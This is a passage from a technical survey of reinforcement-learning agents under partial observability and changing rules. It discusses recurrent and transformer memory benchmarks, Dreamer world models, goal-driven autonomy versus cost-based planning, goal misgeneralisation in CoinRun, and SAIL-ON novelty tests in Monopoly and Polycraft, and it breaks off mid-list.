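For several years, researchers who proposed specialised algorithms for partially observable tasks reported that plain recurrent agents did badly. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, showed that much of the problem was poor implementation. Their own recurrent agents, tuned separately for each benchmark, did at least as well as the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

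GRUs and LSTMs usually performed about equally well, but other choices mattered more. Changing the learning algorithm raised the score from 311 to 2,124 on a simulated four-legged robot with hidden velocities. The part of the agent that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward also needed separate memories. When they shared one, the agent failed to learn either of two simple tasks.

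Including past rewards in the agent's observations raised its score on a walking task from 982 to 1,345, perhaps because the reward partly revealed the robot's hidden speed.

Ni and colleagues also trained "oracle" agents that had access to the hidden state, expecting them to set an upper limit on performance. The oracles often did worse than the recurrent agents, probably because the oracles used settings tuned for the recurrent agents. A comparison with a fully informed agent can therefore be misleading unless that agent is also well trained.

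### Remembering and assigning credit

An agent may fail a long task because it forgets something, or because it never learns which earlier actions led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Many benchmarks mix the two problems, so *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) introduces a pair of mazes designed to separate them.

In the "passive" maze, the agent sees at the start whether the goal will be on the left or the right. It then walks down a long corridor and must turn the correct way at the end. It receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule, so it gets immediate feedback on walking. The only difficulty is remembering which way to turn. An agent that forgets can earn 0.5 on average by guessing, while one that remembers earns 1.

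In the "active" maze, the sign is one step behind the starting point, so the agent has to step back to read it. Like listening in the tiger problem, this step is useful only for the information it provides, which does not help the agent until the end of the corridor. Stepping back is also hard to learn, because reading the sign has no value until the agent knows how to use the information, and the agent can learn that only on attempts in which it has read the sign.

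Transformer agents solved the passive maze even when they had to remember the sign for 1,500 steps. LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they did worse than guessing. But in the active maze, both types failed at 250 steps. Since transformers could remember for much longer, Ni and colleagues attribute their failure to credit assignment. Transformers did outperform LSTMs at around 100 steps, and adding layers helped at that length but not at longer ones.

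Ni and colleagues also found that transformers needed more experience than LSTMs in most of their simulated robot tasks, which require only a few steps of memory. The best choice of memory therefore depends on how far back the useful information lies and how much data the agent can collect.

### Learning from imagined experience

A world model can address both the memory problem and the shortage of data. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) traces the approach from a system that compressed images and predicted how the compressed versions would change, to the PlaNet algorithm, and then to the Dreamer series. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), earlier models inferred the current situation from the latest observation alone, whereas Dreamer also uses its recurrent memory.

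DreamerV3, the third version, repeats the following steps:

1. **Encode.** An encoder combines the latest observation with the recurrent memory hₜ to produce a compact description, zₜ. Together, hₜ and zₜ form the model state.
2. **Predict.** A recurrent network uses the model state and the chosen action to compute the next memory, hₜ₊₁. From this alone, before the next observation arrives, another network predicts zₜ₊₁. Further networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and reconstruct the observation.
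3. **Imagine.** Starting from situations in its recorded experience, the agent runs the model forward without any real observations. The policy chooses actions, the model predicts what follows, and a "critic" network estimates the long-term reward. Training then adjusts the policy to increase it.

The improved policy acts in the real environment and collects more data for the model. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) applies this method to traffic lights, training a controller on traffic that a learned model generates.

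Predicting zₜ₊₁ corresponds to the first half of the belief update, and encoding the new observation corresponds to the correction. During training, Dreamer pulls the prediction and the encoder's output towards each other so that imagined sequences resemble real ones. In principle, the agent can also learn the value of information from these imagined sequences. An accurate model of the tiger problem would produce imagined growls that indicated the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time, so a policy that listened before opening a door would receive more reward in imagination too.

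Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*, that DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the earlier version of the paper, reports that DreamerV3 was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch. A player must complete a long series of steps to reach a diamond while seeing only part of the Minecraft world at a time.

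Scientific American (2025) reported that DreamerV3 needed around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, while expert human players take 20 to 30 minutes. The experts already know the game, so these times do not compare learning speeds. Even after training, DreamerV3 found diamonds only occasionally. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that DreamerV3's recurrent network may lack long-term memory, but the Minecraft result cannot confirm this, because poor exploration or credit assignment could also explain why it found diamonds so rarely.

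*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, a later version of Dreamer whose world model uses a transformer to predict compressed video frames. The agent first learns the world model from recorded videos and actions, then learns to predict rewards and imitate useful behaviour, and finally improves its policy using sequences that the world model generates. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded data. Learning this way is useful where practice is dangerous, but the agent cannot test its model's predictions by trying things out during training.

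NE-Dreamer, a successor to Dreamer described in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), predicts the encoded form of the next observation instead of reconstructing the image, so it need not use capacity to reproduce every pixel. *NashDreamer* (2026) extends Dreamer to two-sided games in which players hide information from each other, so part of what the agent cannot see depends on an opponent.

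### Benchmarks that isolate memory

An agent can score well on a partially observable task without a good memory, because the missing information may not matter. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, propose checking for this by comparing an agent that has more information about the state with one that has less, other things being roughly equal. They call the task "memory improvable" if the agent with more information does better.

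In one popular set of tasks, the researcher hides either the positions or the velocities of a simulated robot's joints. Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with incomplete observations often outperformed memoryless agents that saw everything. The type of network apparently mattered more than the missing information, so an improvement on these tasks would be weak evidence of better memory.

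Tao and colleagues' own benchmark, POBAX, includes only tasks that pass this test. In one, the agent plays the board game Battleship but learns only whether its last shot hit, so it must remember where it has already fired. In another, it finds its way through a maze while seeing only a small area in front of it. Tao and colleagues tested a GRU agent, a GRU agent with an extra training objective designed for partial observability, and a transformer agent, with 30 runs on each task. All three did better than an agent without memory but worse than the better-informed comparison agent. The benchmark leaves out a third maze because it was too hard for all three agents.

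Tao and colleagues compare their Battleship agents with a strategy that makes the best use of past hits and misses, rather than with an agent that can see the ships. An agent that sees the ships would never miss, and no memory could match that. The equivalent in the tiger problem would be to compare an agent's score with the 4 points per door that the best listener earns, rather than the 10 that an agent would earn by seeing the tiger. Any shortfall would then come from the agent's memory or training.

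#### Games in two versions

*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 types of memory on 15 partially observable environments. Its successor, POPGym Arcade, adds a fully visible version of every game, with the same rules and screen format. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven types of memory on ten games in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) had the best overall score, though they caution that other settings could change the ranking.

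The table shows scores for the LRU and MinGRU, a simplified GRU, averaged over three difficulty levels. The scores range from about −1 to 1.

| Game | LRU, full view | LRU, partial view | MinGRU, full view | MinGRU, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Battleship | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Breakout | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.65 | −0.36 |
| Skittles | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
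| Navigator | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Tetris | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the LRU made up for almost all the missing information. In Navigator, where the agent must remember a map, its score fell by more than half. It also lost 0.2 to 0.3 points in Breakout and Skittles, where a few recent screens contain what the agent needs, so long-term memory cannot be the only weakness. Tetris shows no gap between the full and partial views because the agents failed at both. A small gap is therefore a good sign only when the full-view score is high.

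As in the tiger problem, part of a gap may also be the cost of gathering information, which no memory can remove.

Wang and colleagues also compared agents with and without memory on the fully visible games, where memory is unnecessary. On average, all seven types of memory made performance worse. In the easy version of Battleship, for example, a transformer agent scored 0.20 with a full view, while a network without memory scored 0.70. The transformer's score of 0.13 with a partial view therefore reflects difficulty in training as well as in remembering.

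Two types of memory can also reach similar scores for different reasons. With a partial view, MinGRU averaged 0.471 and another type, the gated delta network, averaged 0.469. The gated delta network lost less from the missing information, but its presence reduced performance more when nothing was missing. In tests on two of the games, enlarging the recurrent state tended to reduce the loss from missing information, while adding layers eventually increased the loss that memory caused when nothing was missing.

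#### Memory without training

*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, October 2026) raises the question of how much these benchmarks require an agent to learn what to remember. Wang, He and Jin gave recurrent networks fixed random weights and trained only the surrounding layers, which process the contents of the memory and choose actions.

| Benchmark | LRU, trained | LRU, random | GRU, trained | GRU, random |
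|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym (18 settings) | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Robot control (7 settings) | 832 | 792 | 843 | 773 |
| POPGym Arcade (4 games) | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

The random networks came close to the trained ones and sometimes did better. Even a random recurrent network mixes past inputs into its state in a consistent way, so the trained layers can learn to extract the information they need. In a simple recall test, the random LRU remembered a single bit perfectly for up to 256 steps, and the trained LRU for up to 512. The random and trained GRUs both remembered it for up to 128 steps.

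The result may mean that agents often need only a general record of the recent past, or that the benchmarks are too easy to show the benefit of a memory trained for the task. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with random recurrent networks failed at tasks that involved counting, so the result does not hold for every kind of memory.

### What a memory learns to ignore

A belief computed from an accurate model recovers from a misleading observation once enough good ones arrive, but learned memories are less reliable. In the fully visible versions of the POPGym Arcade games, the current screen contains everything the agent needs. Yet Wang and colleagues found that screens from the first two-thirds of an episode still significantly influenced the agent's estimates of future reward, an effect they call "value smearing".

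Such an influence can cause errors much later. When Wang and colleagues added noise to one past screen, the agent sometimes chose a different action many steps later, and in CartPole the effect could last 100 steps. Shuffling the first few screens also changed later decisions, although each screen was familiar on its own. A one-step unforeseen event could therefore affect an agent's behaviour long afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested only model-free agents, so it is unclear whether latent world models have the same problem.

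A memory can also discard evidence that would matter after a change. Suppose a GRU agent trains on the tiger problem with hearing that is always 85% accurate. It can wipe its memory whenever a door opens without losing any reward, because earlier growls and losses don't help predict where the tiger will be next. If it learns to do this and a fault later inverts its hearing, it will never adapt without further training, because it could recognise the fault only from a run of losses and it forgets each loss before the next.

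A test with fixed rules cannot reveal whether an agent erases its record of past losses, because an agent that keeps the record would earn the same score. Training rewards keeping this record only if it includes changes that make the record useful.

Experiments by Ni and colleagues in 2021 show that recurrent agents can learn to cope with a limited range of changes. They varied hidden physical properties, such as friction, between training episodes but not within them. On one simulated running robot, the recurrent agent did better than an algorithm designed for the worst cases, even in the hardest 10% of test conditions. On a hopping robot, it handled values outside the training range about as well as an agent that was told those values.

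Shorter histories sometimes worked better. On the hopping robot, training on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 raised the success rate outside the training range from 29% to 42%. Agents trained on the longer sequences may have learned patterns that held only for the training values. However, Ni and colleagues chose this example because sequence length made an unusually large difference there. The test also changed only properties that had varied in training, which is much easier to handle than a kind of fault the robot had never met.

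## Experiments on choosing goals

A good memory helps an agent work out its situation, but the agent also needs a goal. Some researchers in automated planning argue that agents facing unforeseen events need a separate step for choosing goals, while others have built planners without one.

### Goal-driven autonomy

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, proposed a design in which the agent reconsiders its goals when events depart from its plan. A planner produces a series of actions and the state it expects after each one. As the agent carries out the plan, four components work in turn:

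1. The discrepancy detector compares the expected state with the observed one.
2. The explanation generator looks for a cause of any difference.
3. The goal formulator uses the explanation to propose a new goal.
4. The goal manager ranks the new goal against those already pending and gives one to the planner.

The last two steps are included because changing the goal may be better than finding another route to the old one. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) gives the example of a naval convoy that meets an unidentified vessel while delivering equipment. The agent could send the convoy back to port, or hold it in place while the escorts identify the vessel.

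Molineaux and colleagues built an agent of this kind called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) and tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator for training US Navy officers. In one scenario, "Iceberg", the agent's ship is carrying cargo when a severe storm begins and a nearby vessel starts to sink. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes the methods ARTUE uses at each step.

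ARTUE's planner first breaks the delivery into smaller tasks and lists the facts that should hold after each action. Signs of a storm are not on the list, so a simple comparison of expected and observed facts reveals a discrepancy. The explanation generator then searches for assumptions that would account for it. Next, the goal formulator applies "principles", expert-written rules that match goals to situations and set each goal's intensity, or importance. Here, the new goal is to shelter the ship. If its intensity is higher than the delivery's, the goal manager puts the delivery on hold and the planner plots a course to shelter. The sinking vessel triggers another goal, rescue, and the agent can return to the delivery once the rescue is complete.

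Detecting discrepancies is harder when sensing takes time or power. Suppose a ship has loaded medical supplies and is sailing to an island. An agent that checks only the effect of its latest action will confirm the ship's position but may not notice that the supplies have gone overboard. An agent that checks the effects of all its past actions will notice, but it will also check many facts that no longer matter. A third option is to work backwards from the goal and check only what the rest of the plan requires. Dannenhauer and colleagues formalise these options and prove that minimising the time or power used for sensing is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as difficult as the POMDP planning problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied. A change of goal also changes what is worth checking. For example, if the ship has to rescue a crew, the agent needs to know how many bunks are empty.

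Molineaux and colleagues concluded from their tests that each of ARTUE's components was necessary. Their 2013 follow-up study also used a strategy game. *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) reports that the agent with goal reasoning did better in that study than both an agent that planned once and one that replanned for its original goal.

Neither of those competing agents could change its initial goal. An agent that can only try to deliver cargo will not rescue anyone, however often it replans. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an agent in these scenarios must be able to respond to more than one concern, but weaker evidence that it needs a separate component to do so.

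### A planner with no goal stage

McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, argue that an agent with a capable planner does not need a separate component for choosing goals. They compare the earlier evidence for that component to removing the carburettor from an engine. The engine stops, but this does not prove that engines need carburettors, because fuel injection or an electric motor might work better.

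Their alternative replaces the list of goals with a list of costs. The agent has one permanent aim, to keep its total cost low, and it plans using a method called hindsight optimisation:

1. Draw N possible worlds from the agent's belief, and fix in advance how every chance event in each world will turn out.
2. Try each available action in every sampled world, and find the cheapest way to continue from there over the next H steps.
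3. Average the costs across the worlds and take the action with the lowest average.

The estimated cost of an action a is therefore

Q(a) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ c(sᵢ, a) + C(sᵢ′) ],

where c(sᵢ, a) is the immediate cost of the action in world i and C(sᵢ′) is the cost of the best plan from the resulting state. With every uncertainty in a sampled world resolved, ordinary planning methods can find that best plan quickly.

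McKenney and Ruml tested the method in a game in which a Navy ship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines. The Navy ship detects submarines only within one square, including diagonally, and automatically damages any that are this close. Every vessel survives one hit, and a second hit destroys it. The costs are as follows:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Navy ship moves one square | 1 |
| Navy ship damaged | 10 |
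| Navy ship destroyed | 40 |
| Cargo ship damaged | 20 |
| Cargo ship destroyed | 80 |

These costs can take the place of a goal stage. Suppose that in 3 of 30 sampled worlds, a submarine is about to damage a cargo ship to the east, and the Navy ship could prevent this by moving one square. The damage costs 20, so staying still has an average cost of 3/30 × 20 = 2. Moving costs 1, so the ship moves. If later observations leave such a submarine in only 1 of 30 samples, staying still costs 0.67 on average and the ship stays. The planner only compares two average costs, and it moves the ship when the chance of an attack is above 5%. To an observer, though, the ship might seem to have adopted the goal of guarding the eastern side and then dropped it.

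The test used 200 random worlds, each a 7 × 7 grid with four cargo ships and one to three submarines. Each method played three trials of 30 steps in every world. The planner drew 30 samples and looked five steps ahead. With five possible moves at each step, it would have to check up to about 470,000 move sequences per decision, but it used standard shortcuts to skip most of them.

On average, hindsight optimisation had lower costs than every alternative except an "omniscient" version of the same planner that could see all the submarines. The alternatives included ships that stayed still, moved at random, patrolled in a rectangle, or patrolled but went to help when a nearby cargo ship came under attack. Another alternative, "Paranoid", used the same planner but never updated its belief about where the submarines were. It still did much better than the patrolling ships, so much of the benefit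 came from planning against submarines that might be there. Tracking the real submarines lowered costs further.

The ship also patrolled without being programmed to. In one run, it initially believed there were no submarines and stayed still to avoid the penalty for moving. When submarines attacked two cargo ships at once, it revised its belief and started to respond. McKenney and Ruml describe this as implicit goal reasoning.

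Paredes and Ruml had made the same argument in 2017 with a simpler game, in which a harvester collects food and avoids an enemy. In one run, the harvester was heading for food at a known location when it found some closer to home, and it took that back instead. The planner switched without any rule for changing goals, but this was a single run on a row of ten squares.

#### How far the result goes

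McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE, so their experiment does not show which approach is better. They note that the two kinds of patrol resemble the agents that ARTUE had beaten, which makes the comparison indirect. The grid is also much simpler than the Navy's simulator, where time and space are continuous.

McKenney and Ruml also set the costs by hand. With one step left and a choice between losing the Navy ship and losing a cargo ship, the planner would sacrifice the Navy ship, because its loss costs 40 and the cargo ship's costs 80. Swapping the two numbers would reverse the decision. ARTUE also relies on priorities that people set in advance, though its designers write them as rules and intensities rather than costs.

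The planner's model already included submarines and the maximum number there could be, so it covered the possibility of an attack even when the time or place was unexpected. The model wrongly assumed that each submarine chose a cargo ship at random and hunted it until the ship sank, when in fact submarines switched to whichever ship they could intercept soonest. The planner coped with this error, so it can tolerate at least a small mistake in the rules. A storm or a sinking crew would have been a much harder test, and McKenney and Ruml leave such features to future work.

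Like QMDP, hindsight optimisation assigns no value to gathering information, because it finds the best plan for each sampled world separately, as if the agent were about to learn which world it was in. Paredes and Ruml acknowledge that the method may not find the best action even with unlimited samples. This limitation hardly matters in the submarine game, where sonar is free and automatic, but it would matter if the ship had to stop and listen.

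### The case for a separate goal stage

Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, agrees that an agent does not need to reason about goals if its designer can write down the right goal for every situation it might meet, because the agent can look up the answer. Goal reasoning is for environments where nobody can do this and no human operator is always available to take over. A table of costs for ships and submarines is an example of the first case, because it covers every event in the game.

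ARTUE also has this problem. Powell and colleagues point out that it cannot respond to a new kind of situation unless experts have written a rule for that situation. An agent with a separate stage for choosing goals still needs a source of knowledge about what matters.

In *Goal Reasoning*, a workshop collection edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013), Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe an agent driving a simulated car that hits a patch of ice while turning. When the car doesn't turn enough, an ordinary controller turns the wheel further, which would be right on a dry road, and the car crashes into a building. A second version of the agent compares the car's movement with its predictions, detects the loss of control, and suspends its goal of following the route. It switches to safety goals, with rules for steering in the direction of movement and braking. The car misses its turn but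 stops safely, and the agent plans a new route. It also adds ice to its list of hazards, so it drives around the next patch.

This works because the agent stops relying on the model that has just failed. A cost-minimising planner would keep turning the wheel, because it evaluates every option with that same model, which predicts that turning will work. A goal such as "avoid a crash" makes sense whatever caused the problem, so the designer can include it without having thought of ice.

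The designer still has to supply actions that will work, and steering into a skid is a rule for slippery roads. A planner whose model included a small chance of low grip could also have found the right response itself. The example is only a demonstration, so it includes no success rates for either version. It suggests using a planner for events that its model covers and simple safety goals when its predictions fail.

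A goal stage can also choose what a learning algorithm practises. *Towards life-long adaptive agents*, by Parashar, Goel and colleagues, describes a Minecraft agent with a stored plan for fetching a gold block from another room. A glass wall then replaces the open doorway, and the agent has no information about glass. A monitoring component compares laser scans of the room with those from the last successful run, finds the step that no longer works, and sets a goal and rewards for a reinforcement learner. The learner finds a way past the wall by trial and error, and the agent stores it for future use. In early tests this was faster than reinforcement learning alone. However, Parashar and colleagues assume complete, noise-free observations, so any difference between two scans means that the room has changed.

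### Learning goals from an expert

Writing the rules for choosing goals takes a lot of work, so Powell and colleagues built T-ARTUE, a version of ARTUE that learns them. T-ARTUE stores cases, each of which records the situation, the discrepancy, its explanation, the goal an expert recommended, and the goal's intensity. When something unexpected happens, T-ARTUE finds the most similar case and adopts its goal. The less similar the case, the more likely the agent is to ask the expert instead.

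Powell and colleagues trained T-ARTUE for 30 trials on each of two scenarios, a submarine hunt and Iceberg, with a program playing the expert. They compared it with the original ARTUE, which uses handwritten rules. T-ARTUE consistently reached 90% of ARTUE's performance after 5 trials in the submarine hunt and after 15 in Iceberg. It asked an average of 27 questions per training run in the submarine hunt and 11 in Iceberg, where nearly all came in the first ten trials.

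T-ARTUE has difficulty working out which facts made a goal appropriate. A typical case contains 40 to 70 facts, and usually only one to five of them matter. For example, the agent may correctly seek shelter from a storm, but partly because a helicopter is at the same coordinates as in an earlier case. The expert can correct this by marking the signs of a storm as the only relevant facts. When Powell and colleagues prevented the expert from criticising the agent's choices after each trial, performance sometimes collapsed. An early wrong assumption could persist because the agent's own questions never revealed it.

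### When rewards fit two goals

An agent that learns only from rewards can make the same kind of mistake, but it has no list of relevant facts that someone could correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right.

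The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so agents earned the same reward whether their goal was to reach the coin or to go to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to find out which goal the agents had learned. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the clothing game, by contrast, the agent lost its competence and repeated a wrong answer indefinitely. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly designed reward, because the reward in CoinRun was always for the coin.

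The agents could not have learned which goal was right from more training on the same levels, just as the agent in the tiger problem could not distinguish the inverted sensor from the swapped payoffs by playing further. In such cases, a network learns whichever behaviour its design and training happen to favour, and going right may be easier to learn than recognising a coin.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys they did not need. Collecting keys, which had been useful only for opening chests, seemed to have become a goal in itself.

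"Goal" here describes behaviour. The CoinRun agent has no goal stage, and an observer could equally say that it had formed a habit of running right. An explicit goal stage would not have solved the problem, because T-ARTUE has one and still learned to consider the helicopter. But it would have made the error easier to find, because T-ARTUE's expert can read the facts behind a decision, while the CoinRun agent's error becomes obvious only after someone moves the coin.

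#### Varying what happens in training

One remedy is to move the coin during training as well. Langosco and colleagues found that agents ignored the coin much less often when just a few percent of training levels had it in a random place. In these levels, the agent earns a reward for reaching the coin but not for reaching the end, so the two goals no longer fit the data equally well.

If such levels are very rare, however, an agent loses little reward by ignoring them. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, and an agent that always runs right touches it by accident in 30% of those. The agent misses only 0.7% of the available reward. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so it may do little to correct the agent's behaviour.

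In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues favoured training an agent to minimise its largest regret on any level instead of maximising its average reward. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. If the coin is worth 1, an agent that runs past it has a regret of 1 on that level, however rare such levels are. They proved that an agent that nearly maximises average reward can still pursue the wrong goal, while one that nearly minimises its largest regret cannot. In simple grid games, training methods that select high-regret levels were more resistant to this problem than random selection, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

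Both remedies require training levels in which the two goals call for different behavior. A designer who suspects the problem can easily create such levels in CoinRun. A designer who has not noticed that the coin is always on the right may never let the software place it anywhere else, which leaves the goal ambiguous in every level. The coin's move is then an unforeseen event for the designer as well as for the agent. A change to the environment can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal even when the agent observes the change perfectly and can still reach the intended goal.

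### Targets that agents set for themselves

Some agents choose intermediate targets as they go, which can make a long task manageable because the agent only needs to find its way from one target to the next. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes one such system, called Skipper. A generative model proposes a handful of states that the agent might pass through, and other networks estimate what moving between them would involve. The agent can then use these states and estimates as a small map of the task to choose a route.

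The weakness is that the model may generate states that the agent can't reach. Some are permanently unreachable, such as a position inside a solid wall. Others are unreachable only for now, such as a state in which the agent holds a key it has already used up, though it will be able to pick up a new one in the next episode. Zhao found that most agents that plan with generated targets have no protection against this. They accept unreachable targets as readily as reachable ones and then behave erratically as they pursue them.

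Even a fairly reliable model can cause frequent problems because the agent chooses among many proposals. Suppose 5% of proposed targets are impossible and the agent considers 20 at a time. The chance that at least one is impossible is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent wrongly believes impossible targets are valuable and easy to reach, it will tend to select them, so they will affect far more than 5% of its decisions.

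Hindsight relabelling, a common training technique, can leave an agent unprepared for targets it cannot reach. If a robot tries to reach one room and ends up in another, the technique relabels the attempt as a successful trip to the second room. This lets the robot learn from every failure. But if all the relabelled targets are places the robot reached, it never sees an example of an unreachable target, and its estimates for them are guesses.

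Zhao's solution is to add an evaluator, a network that learns whether each proposed target is feasible, so that the agent can reject infeasible ones. This is similar to learning a distance. Suppose a network estimates the number of steps to a target, and training repeatedly sets this estimate to one plus the estimate from the next state, stopping when the agent arrives. The estimate settles at 3 for a target three steps away but keeps rising for a target the agent never reaches, so a designer can treat anything above a certain limit as impossible. The training examples must include targets that the model proposed but the agent did not reach.

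Adding the evaluator significantly improved several kinds of planning agent. Zhao also used it with agents that learn from imagined experience, as the Dreamer systems do. In these agents, an impossible state can cause harm even if the agent never tries to reach it. If the agent gives a high value to an imagined state that cannot occur, training may raise the value of the real states that seem to lead to it, and the agent then starts to prefer those real states. Rejecting the impossible states prevents these misleading updates.

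An evaluator of this kind learns from past experience, so it could become wrong when the environment changes. After a road closes, it may still approve a destination that traffic can no longer reach. If a locked door is now open, it may still reject the room behind it, and an agent that never tries to enter the room will get no evidence that the evaluator is wrong. Under partial observability, whether a target is reachable may also depend on something the agent cannot see, such as whether the door is locked. The agent then needs a probability that it can reach the target, and it may have to try the door to find out whether it is locked.

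## Experiments in games and simulators whose rules change

An agent's estimates of what its actions will do come from past experience or from its designer, and a change of rules can make those estimates wrong. Researchers test how well agents cope by preparing them for one set of rules, changing the rules without warning, and measuring how the agents perform afterwards.

### The standard test

The agent first performs a task in a familiar environment to establish its normal score. The experimenter then changes the environment without warning and keeps the change in place until the end of the test. The experimenter records whether the agent raises false alarms before the change, whether it reports the change, how far its score falls and how quickly the score recovers.

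In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) sets out what such a test requires. The agent gets only limited experience of the changed environment, so it cannot relearn from scratch. It has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose the cause and revise the part of its knowledge that is at fault. For example, an underwater vehicle that keeps veering to the right must determine whether the cause is a cross current or a misaligned propeller.

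DARPA's SAIL-ON programme used this design to compare agents from competing teams. Its test domains included the board game Monopoly and Polycraft, a modified version of Minecraft. Each agent played a series of games, called a tournament, and the change arrived partway through. Agents could not go offline to retrain, according to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025). A separate team wrote the changes used for evaluation and kept them secret from the agents' developers.

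A detection counts as correct only if the agent first reports a change after it happens, so an agent cannot score well by reporting a change in every game.

Detecting a change and adapting to it are separate tasks, though they may be related. In *NovPhy*, which uses the SAIL-ON design for physical puzzles, human players usually noticed a change in the first level that contained it. In some scenarios, players who took longer to notice also adapted less well. This is only a correlation, and more skilled players may be better at both.

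*Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, 2024) argues that systems should be "antifragile", meaning that they not only recover from a change but get better at handling adverse events as they experience them, as the immune system does. A tournament with a single change cannot test this, because the agent never faces a second one. Langley proposes plotting an agent's score through several changes, which would show whether later recoveries are faster.

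### Monopoly with altered rules

In Monopoly, players buy properties and charge rent to anyone who lands on them. A player who owns every property of one colour can build houses there, which raises the rent steeply. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, make up one colour group.

In a paper on a system they demonstrated in 2020, Kejriwal and Thomas use these two properties to show that a visible change may or may not matter. If both turn lime green, the board looks different but the best strategy stays the same. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, each property becomes a colour group of its own, and a player can build on either without owning the other. A detector that looks for new colours would respond the same way to both changes, although only the second calls for a new strategy.

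A change can also be hard to see. One of Kejriwal and Thomas's examples is a heavily biased die, which leaves the board unchanged and produces only familiar rolls. If one of the two dice starts to show a six half the time, a total of twelve becomes three times as likely, which could change which properties are worth buying. If the agent sees each die separately and knows what kind of bias to look for, the CUSUM method would detect this bias in about 24 rolls, with one false alarm per 1,000 rolls. An agent that keeps no tally would never notice. Kejriwal and Thomas do not measure how much a biased die affects the results, so the example does not show that such a change is decisive.

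Their demonstration also shows how agents that cannot adapt may get stuck. In one version, every property except Boardwalk and Park Place turns green, so only two colour groups remain. In most runs, two players each bought one of the pair, and neither would give it up. Every player collected $200 per lap, so the game tended to go on forever.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports SAIL-ON results for a Monopoly agent based on planning. Each trial had 100 games against three preprogrammed opponents, so a player of equal skill would win about 25% of the games. The table shows some of the results. "Class" changes introduce new kinds of object, "attribute" changes alter properties of existing objects, such as colour or price, and "representation" changes alter how the game presents them.

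| Change | Agent's detection rate | Agent's win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The agent missed most of the hard representation changes and still won more often than usual, so missing them apparently did little harm. With hard class changes, it detected twice as many as its best competitor (48% against 24%) but won far fewer games. An agent's detection rate therefore poorly predicts how well it will perform after a change.

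### A planner that revises its own knowledge

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues) presents one of the most complete systems for this kind of test. The system combines symbolic planning, counterfactual reasoning (working out what would happen under different conditions), reinforcement learning and computer vision.

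The agent's task in Polycraft is to make a pogo stick, and it sees only the room it is in. It has to chop wood, mine diamonds and platinum, trade with other characters, collect rubber from a tree and assemble the parts, while a rival competes for the same materials.

A knowledge base lists the facts the agent knows and, for each action, the conditions it requires and the effects it should have. A planner uses this list to find a series of actions that leads to the goal. Three components look for changes:

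- The goal manager compares the expected effects of each action with what happens.
- The agent model predicts what other characters will do and flags unlikely actions. It is a neural network trained on their normal behaviour.
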